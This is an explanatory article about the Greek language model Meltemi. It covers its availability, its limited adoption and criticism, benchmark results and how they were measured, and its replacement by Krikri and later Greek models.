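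The comparison with ChatGPT conveys what sort of program Meltemi is but was misleading about how people could use it. ChatGPT was a finished service that anyone could open in a browser. In June 2024 the general public could not yet try Meltemi online because the team still had technical problems to solve, according to Greek News Agenda's account of the *Kathimerini* interview. Anyone with the necessary skills and hardware had been able to download the model since March, so Cosmos Philly was wrong to report that only research institutions and commercial partners had access.

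Greek News Agenda also overstated the size of the corpus by about half because it treated tokens as words. At Meltemi's rate of 1.52 tokens per Greek word, the 28.5 billion Greek tokens used for version 1 come to about 19 billion words.

By mid-January 2025 ILSP had a public chat page for Meltemi. On 9 February it presented Krikri and invited people to try it online instead, so Meltemi may have been the institute's main public chatbot only briefly. *Kathimerini* also covered Krikri, according to Athena Research Center's *Llama-Krikri*.

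In November 2025, more than a year and a half after Meltemi's release, the headline of Proto Thema's *Artificial intelligence speaks Greek* credited the company Kiefer with the first large language model in Greek. However, the newspaper Naftemporiki listed Meltemi among the country's existing open models in *Tech firm Kiefer launches Greek language 27 billion parameter AI model*.

### Who used it

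Katsamanis said in June 2024 that ILSP was talking to at least 50 companies and organizations about using Meltemi in their products or services. According to Greek News Agenda, small and medium-sized firms were already building products on customized versions of the model for health, education, tourism and culture. ILSP was itself developing a digital assistant that could answer students' questions about their lessons, write exercises and simplify textbook passages.

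None of these accounts names a customer or a finished product. In September 2025 more than 70 people attended an Athena Research Center event in Thessaloniki on Greek language models in business. The center's *LLMs Made in Greece* (2025) lists speakers from IBM Research, Gnomon Informatics, Avokado, Tetragon and PCG International, but does not say that any of them used Meltemi. Firms may well be using Meltemi, since the license doesn't require them to disclose it, but there is little public evidence that they are.

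The available download counts are low. In late May 2026, the chat version's Hugging Face page listed 216 downloads for the previous month. By early April 2026, ILSP's *Meltemi Instruct Large Language Model for the Greek language*, a package for the program Ollama, had been downloaded 772 times in about a year. Both counts date from long after Meltemi's peak, and by then the Hugging Face page had a banner recommending Krikri. The counts also exclude the first chat version and copies from other sources, so they don't measure how many people used Meltemi in 2024.

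In *Meltemi llamafile & gguf*, the developer Florents Tselai combined the chat version and the software needed to run it into a single file. The file works on Windows, macOS and Linux and opens a chat page in the browser, so it gave people a simple way to use Meltemi on their own computers.

### Little public criticism

The package led to one of the few public discussions of Meltemi among developers, on the forum Hacker News in about October 2024. The thread, fforflo's *Llamafile for Meltemi*, received 28 points, but nobody in it discussed the quality of the model's Greek. One person could not get the model to load, and another welcomed it because there was "too much English focused stuff". The sharpest complaint came from a commenter who objected to the name "meltemi" as a Turkish word and preferred the ancient Greek "Etesiai".

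Researchers have published little direct criticism either. Some studies of Greek left Meltemi out. *Open or Closed LLM for Lesser-Resourced Languages?* (2025) compared an open and a closed model on seven Greek tasks, and chose Meta's much larger Llama-70b as the open one. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which adapts other models to search Greek documents and answer questions from them, cites Meltemi and Krikri but does not test them. It calls this omission "a real gap", because without a Greek-adapted model to compare against, the study cannot separate the effect of its method from the effect of its choice of base model.

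## Test results and the models that overtook Meltemi

ILSP tested Meltemi on six sets of multiple-choice questions in Greek. Voukoutis and colleagues produced four by machine-translating well-known English tests. ARC consists of science exam questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, and TruthfulQA is about common misconceptions. The fifth set, Belebele, has 900 questions about short passages and exists in 122 languages, but it was also first written in English. Only the sixth set was originally in Greek, with about 2,000 questions from past medical exams of the Greek agency that recognizes foreign degrees.

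In most of these tests, the prompt starts with solved questions, from five for MMLU to 25 for ARC, because a base model needs examples of the pattern it should continue. The evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, then typically takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

### What the Greek training gained and cost

The paper's results for version 1.5, in percent, are as follows.

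| Test | Mistral 7B | Meltemi base | Meltemi chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, Greek | 27.2 | 47.2 | 40.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Greek | 44.9 | 45.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag, Greek | 35.2 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| MMLU, Greek | 28.4 | 42.5 | 45.9 |
| Belebele, Greek | 35.8 | 68.7 | 75.5 |
| Medical exams, Greek | 27.8 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
| **Greek average** | **33.2** | **52.9** | **54.6** |
| ARC Challenge, English | 60.0 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
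| TruthfulQA, English | 42.2 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| HellaSwag, English | 83.3 | 79.6 | 78.3 |
| MMLU, English | 64.2 | 56.9 | 57.0 |
| Winogrande, English | 78.4 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| GSM8K, English | 34.5 | 22.1 | 32.8 |
| **English average** | **60.4** | **54.4** | **57.7** |

In Greek, Mistral 7B scored 27.2% on ARC and 28.4% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. ILSP's training raised the average Greek score by 19.7 points, with gains of more than 30 points on HellaSwag and Belebele. The base Meltemi model still did better in English, answering 56.9% of MMLU questions correctly compared with 42.5% in Greek, though errors in the translated questions may explain some of the gap.

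The average score on the English tests fell by 6 points. The biggest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score fell by more than a third even though ILSP had included mathematical documents in the training text. Voukoutis and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style between the Greek and English data and to the limited capacity of a 7B model, but they did not test either explanation.

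The chat version recovered most of the loss in mathematics, scoring 32.8% on GSM8K. It also gained about 11 points on the English TruthfulQA, and these two tests account for the whole rise in the English average. It remained 7 points below Mistral on MMLU, so the chat training seems to have restored some problem-solving skill but little of the lost knowledge. The comparison somewhat favors Meltemi because it is between Meltemi's chat version and Mistral's base model.

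Other teams had seen the same trade-off. Voukoutis and colleagues report that LeoLM gained 4.8 points in German and lost 2.6 in English, while Swallow, a Japanese model built on Mistral 7B, gained 8 points in Japanese and lost 5.3 in English. Meltemi gained much more in Greek and lost about as much in English as Swallow did. Mistral's very low starting score in Greek is a likely reason, but the gains are not directly comparable because the tests differ between languages.

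### Why the reported gains differ

ILSP has announced average gains for Meltemi over Mistral 7B of 14.9, 20.2 and 20.5 points. Most of the increase in the announced gain came from a change of evaluation harness that lowered Mistral's score.

| Source | Meltemi version | Mistral's Greek average | Meltemi's Greek average | Difference | Gain stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 release, March 2024 | 1 | 36.5 | 51.4 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
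| Paper, July 2024 | 1.5 | 33.2 | 52.9 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| Slides, January 2025 | 1 | 32.5 | 51.4 | 18.9 | None |
| Slides, January 2025 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 52.8 | 20.3 | 20.5 |

Voukoutis and colleagues tested version 1 with a program called lm-eval-harness and version 1.5 with a modified copy of another, lighteval. Mistral 7B's score on Belebele fell from 45.0% to 35.8% after the switch, although the model itself had not changed.

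The slides by Katsouros allow a fairer comparison because they list scores from the newer harness for both versions of Meltemi. Version 1 averaged 51.4% and version 1.5 averaged 52.8%, so the update itself added only about 1.4 points. Version 1 had the same average with the older harness by coincidence. With the newer harness, its scores on Belebele and the medical exams rose by about 5 points each, while its scores fell by 7.5 points on TruthfulQA and 4.6 on MMLU.

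The slides may also explain why the paper's text gives a gain of 20.2 points when the scores in its table give 19.7. They list Mistral's Greek MMLU score as 24.8%, compared with 28.4% in the paper. With the lower score, the gain is just under 20.3 points. The team may have corrected the table and forgotten to update the text.

The 7.8-point gain that ILSP reports for the new chat version is less certain. The table on the model's download page repeats Mistral's scores from the older harness, while the new chat version's scores match those in the paper. If the old chat version's scores also date from the first release, the gain comes from comparing results across two harnesses. Katsouros's slides give the new chat version an average of 55.6%, a point higher than the paper's.

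In ILSP's later paper on Krikri, Roussis and colleagues tested the Meltemi 1.5 base model again on the six Greek sets and got an average of 47.9%, five points lower than before. Its HellaSwag score fell from 65.8% to 53.8%. The model's English scores hardly changed, so the cause probably lies in the Greek test sets or in how the harness handled them.

In the same evaluation, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.7%, slightly more than Meltemi, without any extra Greek training. Meta released it in July 2024, the same month as Meltemi 1.5. Meltemi scored higher on the medical exams, with 42.2% to Llama's 33.4%, but Llama was nearly 12 points ahead on Belebele.

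### Questions from Greek exams

Translated tests can carry over errors and foreign assumptions, just as translated training data can. Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *GreekMMLU* by collecting 21,805 multiple-choice questions written in Greek. The questions come mostly from official exams and cover 45 subjects, from primary school to professional level. One question is which deities of Greek mythology are associated with the arts and letters (the Muses).

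The researchers extracted the questions from websites and documents and used Anthropic's Claude models to repair damaged text. Greek speakers then checked the results, and the researchers estimated that about 2% of the questions were faulty before the final corrections. The researchers kept 4,948 questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. The scores below are for the public questions, in percent.

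| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Krikri 8B Instruct | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat version | 62.2 | 64.8 |
| Meltemi 7B Instruct v1.5 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.6 | 64.7 |
| Meltemi 7B v1.5, base | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| Meltemi 7B v1, base | 50.8 | 58.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 49.3 | 51.6 |
| Guessing | 30.4 | 30.4 |

Meltemi's chat version scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B when the models were given no examples and slightly lower when they were given five. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a newer model with little more than half as many parameters, beat Meltemi in both cases. All of these small models scored far below Gemini 3 Flash, which is not open.

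The study does not include the version of Mistral 7B that ILSP started from, so it cannot show exactly how much the Greek training added. The closest substitute is a later chat version of Mistral 7B, which scored 11.7 points lower than Meltemi's chat version when both were tested without examples. That gap is a rough guide at best, because the two models also differ in their chat training.

The July 2024 update looks more useful on GreekMMLU than on ILSP's own tests. The version 1.5 base model beat version 1 by about 2 points without examples and by nearly 5 points with five examples. On subjects specific to Greece, such as its history and traditions, the score without examples rose from 41.0% to 56.3%. The additional Greek text is a plausible cause. ILSP's tests were mostly translated, so they would have been poor at detecting this kind of improvement.

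### Tests on an ordinary computer

In *Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering*, Mastrokostas, Giarelis and Karacapilidis (2026) compared 11 chat models under more modest conditions. They compressed the open models to 4 bits to run them on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The models wrote out their answers, and a program searched the text for the chosen option.

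The researchers used five existing test sets and a new one, DemosQA, with 600 questions from the Greek section of Reddit. Each question has four answers by users, and the one with the most votes counts as correct. A high score on DemosQA therefore means that a model agrees with popular opinion on Reddit, which is not always right. The table gives each model's average score over three phrasings of the request.

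| Test set | Original language | Meltemi 1.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Krikri 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | Greek | 32.0 | 25.6 | 45.8 |
| Civil service exams | Greek | 55.1 | 49.1 | 63.7 |
| INCLUDE (academic and professional exams) | Greek | 40.0 | 35.2 | 51.6 |
| DemosQA | Greek | 47.0 | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| TruthfulQA | English | 35.5 | 38.9 | 48.7 |
| Belebele | English | 61.2 | 69.7 | 80.5 |

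Meltemi beat Llama 3.1 8B on all three sets of Greek exams but lost on both translated sets. This suggests that ILSP's training gave Meltemi knowledge about Greece that Llama lacked, while Llama was better at general reading and reasoning. Meltemi's 32.0% on the medical exams is far below the 48.0% in ILSP's paper. This time the model had no solved examples to learn from, and the compression may have reduced its accuracy.

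Meltemi's scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a plain instruction to choose the best answer, it averaged 47.0% over the six sets. Telling the model that it was a language model for Greek barely changed the average (46.6%), but when the researchers also asked it to reason step by step, the average fell to 41.8%. The reasoning prompt produced lower scores than the plain one on every set except DemosQA.

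Llama's average rose from 41.3% with the plain instruction to 48.0% with step-by-step reasoning, so either model can score higher depending on the prompt. Mastrokostas and colleagues suggest that the weaker models made up facts as they reasoned. Another possibility is that the program more often failed to find a valid choice in Meltemi's longer answers, which it then recorded as "No match".

### Finance and grammar

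*Plutus* (Peng, Giannouris and colleagues, 2025) tested Meltemi and 21 other models on Greek financial texts. The tasks included finding names and amounts in annual reports, summarizing the reports and answering exam questions. The researchers concluded that Meltemi lacked the financial expertise to do well. Their own model, Plutus-8B, which they had trained on Greek financial data, had the highest average score.

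The other study, *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026), tests grammar. Greek nouns, adjectives and verbs change form far more than English ones, and a verb can have around a hundred forms. *MORFES* uses 500 items to test whether models get these forms right, mostly with less common words that a model is unlikely to have memorized. Meltemi's chat version picked the right form 76.8% of the time when given four choices, but got only 13.6% of the items right when it had to write the forms itself. Krikri scored 81.6% and 30.2%.

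Perros and colleagues suggest that the Greek models rely more on memorized forms than on rules. That may be true, but some of Meltemi's grammar errors may be formatting errors. The test required the models to write one form per line, without pronouns or grammatical labels, and Meltemi is poor at following such instructions. In the same study, it fully met the requirements of only 35.1% of the prompts in IFEval, an English test of instruction-following. The researchers work for KIEFER, the Greek company that developed the highest-scoring model.

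### Krikri replaces Meltemi

ILSP presented Krikri in February 2025, less than a year after Meltemi. Krikri is based on Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Meltemi was based on Mistral 7B. Roussis and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B already handled Greek about as well as Meltemi did. Training it on a corpus with 56.7 billion Greek tokens raised its average on the six Greek tests from 48.7% to 59.5%. Its final English average was 67.0%, slightly higher than Llama's.

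Krikri's context length grew to about 128,000 tokens. ILSP estimates that this is enough for 80,000 Greek words, the length of a book and about 15 times as much as Meltemi can process. It also handles Ancient Greek and is better than Meltemi at writing code. Training took about 50 days on 16 NVIDIA H200 processors, roughly three times as long as Meltemi's final run.

Meltemi's successor, Krikri, has a more restrictive license. Meltemi uses Apache 2.0, while Krikri comes under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, which allows commercial use but sets more conditions. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and the names of derived models must begin with "Llama", which is why Krikri's full name is Llama-Krikri-8B.

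In banners on Meltemi's download pages, ILSP recommends Krikri instead, citing an 11.6-point lead over Meltemi on Greek tasks for the base model and a 34.8-point lead on a Greek translation of IFEval for the chat version. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Meltemi scored 32.7% on the Greek version, Llama 3.1 8B 45.8% and Krikri 67.5%. When GPT-4o graded conversations in Greek on a ten-point scale, Meltemi got 6.25, Llama 6.46 and Krikri 7.96.

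ILSP took these measurements itself, but the independent studies support the recommendation. Krikri beat Meltemi by 5.5 points on GreekMMLU with no examples in the prompt, and by wider margins on all six test sets in the study by Mastrokostas and colleagues.

### Greek models in late 2026

The next open models for Greek were more than three times as large as Meltemi. In April 2026 KIEFER announced the 28-billion-parameter Sophea K1, according to Proto Thema's *KIEFER AI Open Hackathon 2026* (2026). That summer the company released Sophea-Titan-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that can process images as well as text. Naftemporiki reports that businesses and public bodies can run it on their own machines, which was also one of the arguments for Meltemi.

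A second 27-billion-parameter model, described in KIEFER's *Sophea-Genesis-1*, specializes in correct Greek word forms and has the same Apache 2.0 license as Meltemi. KIEFER built it on Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In KIEFER's tests, Genesis and Titan both scored 83.4% on GreekMMLU, compared with 67.3% for Krikri and 63.7% for Meltemi.

Qwen3.6-27B scored 79.5% on GreekMMLU without KIEFER's training, so most of Genesis's knowledge came from its base model. The training improved grammar more, raising the share of items with every form written correctly from 63% to 84%. By contrast, the base model ILSP used in 2024 could barely answer questions in Greek.

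ILSP's plans for a larger model depend on Pharos, a Greek government project to give researchers and companies computing power and other support for AI. According to EKT's *Launch of the AI Factory "Pharos"*, the project includes collecting training data for a large Greek language model. In an interview described in Athena Research Center's *Greek Language Models*, Katsouros called Pharos a springboard for more ambitious models than Meltemi and Krikri.
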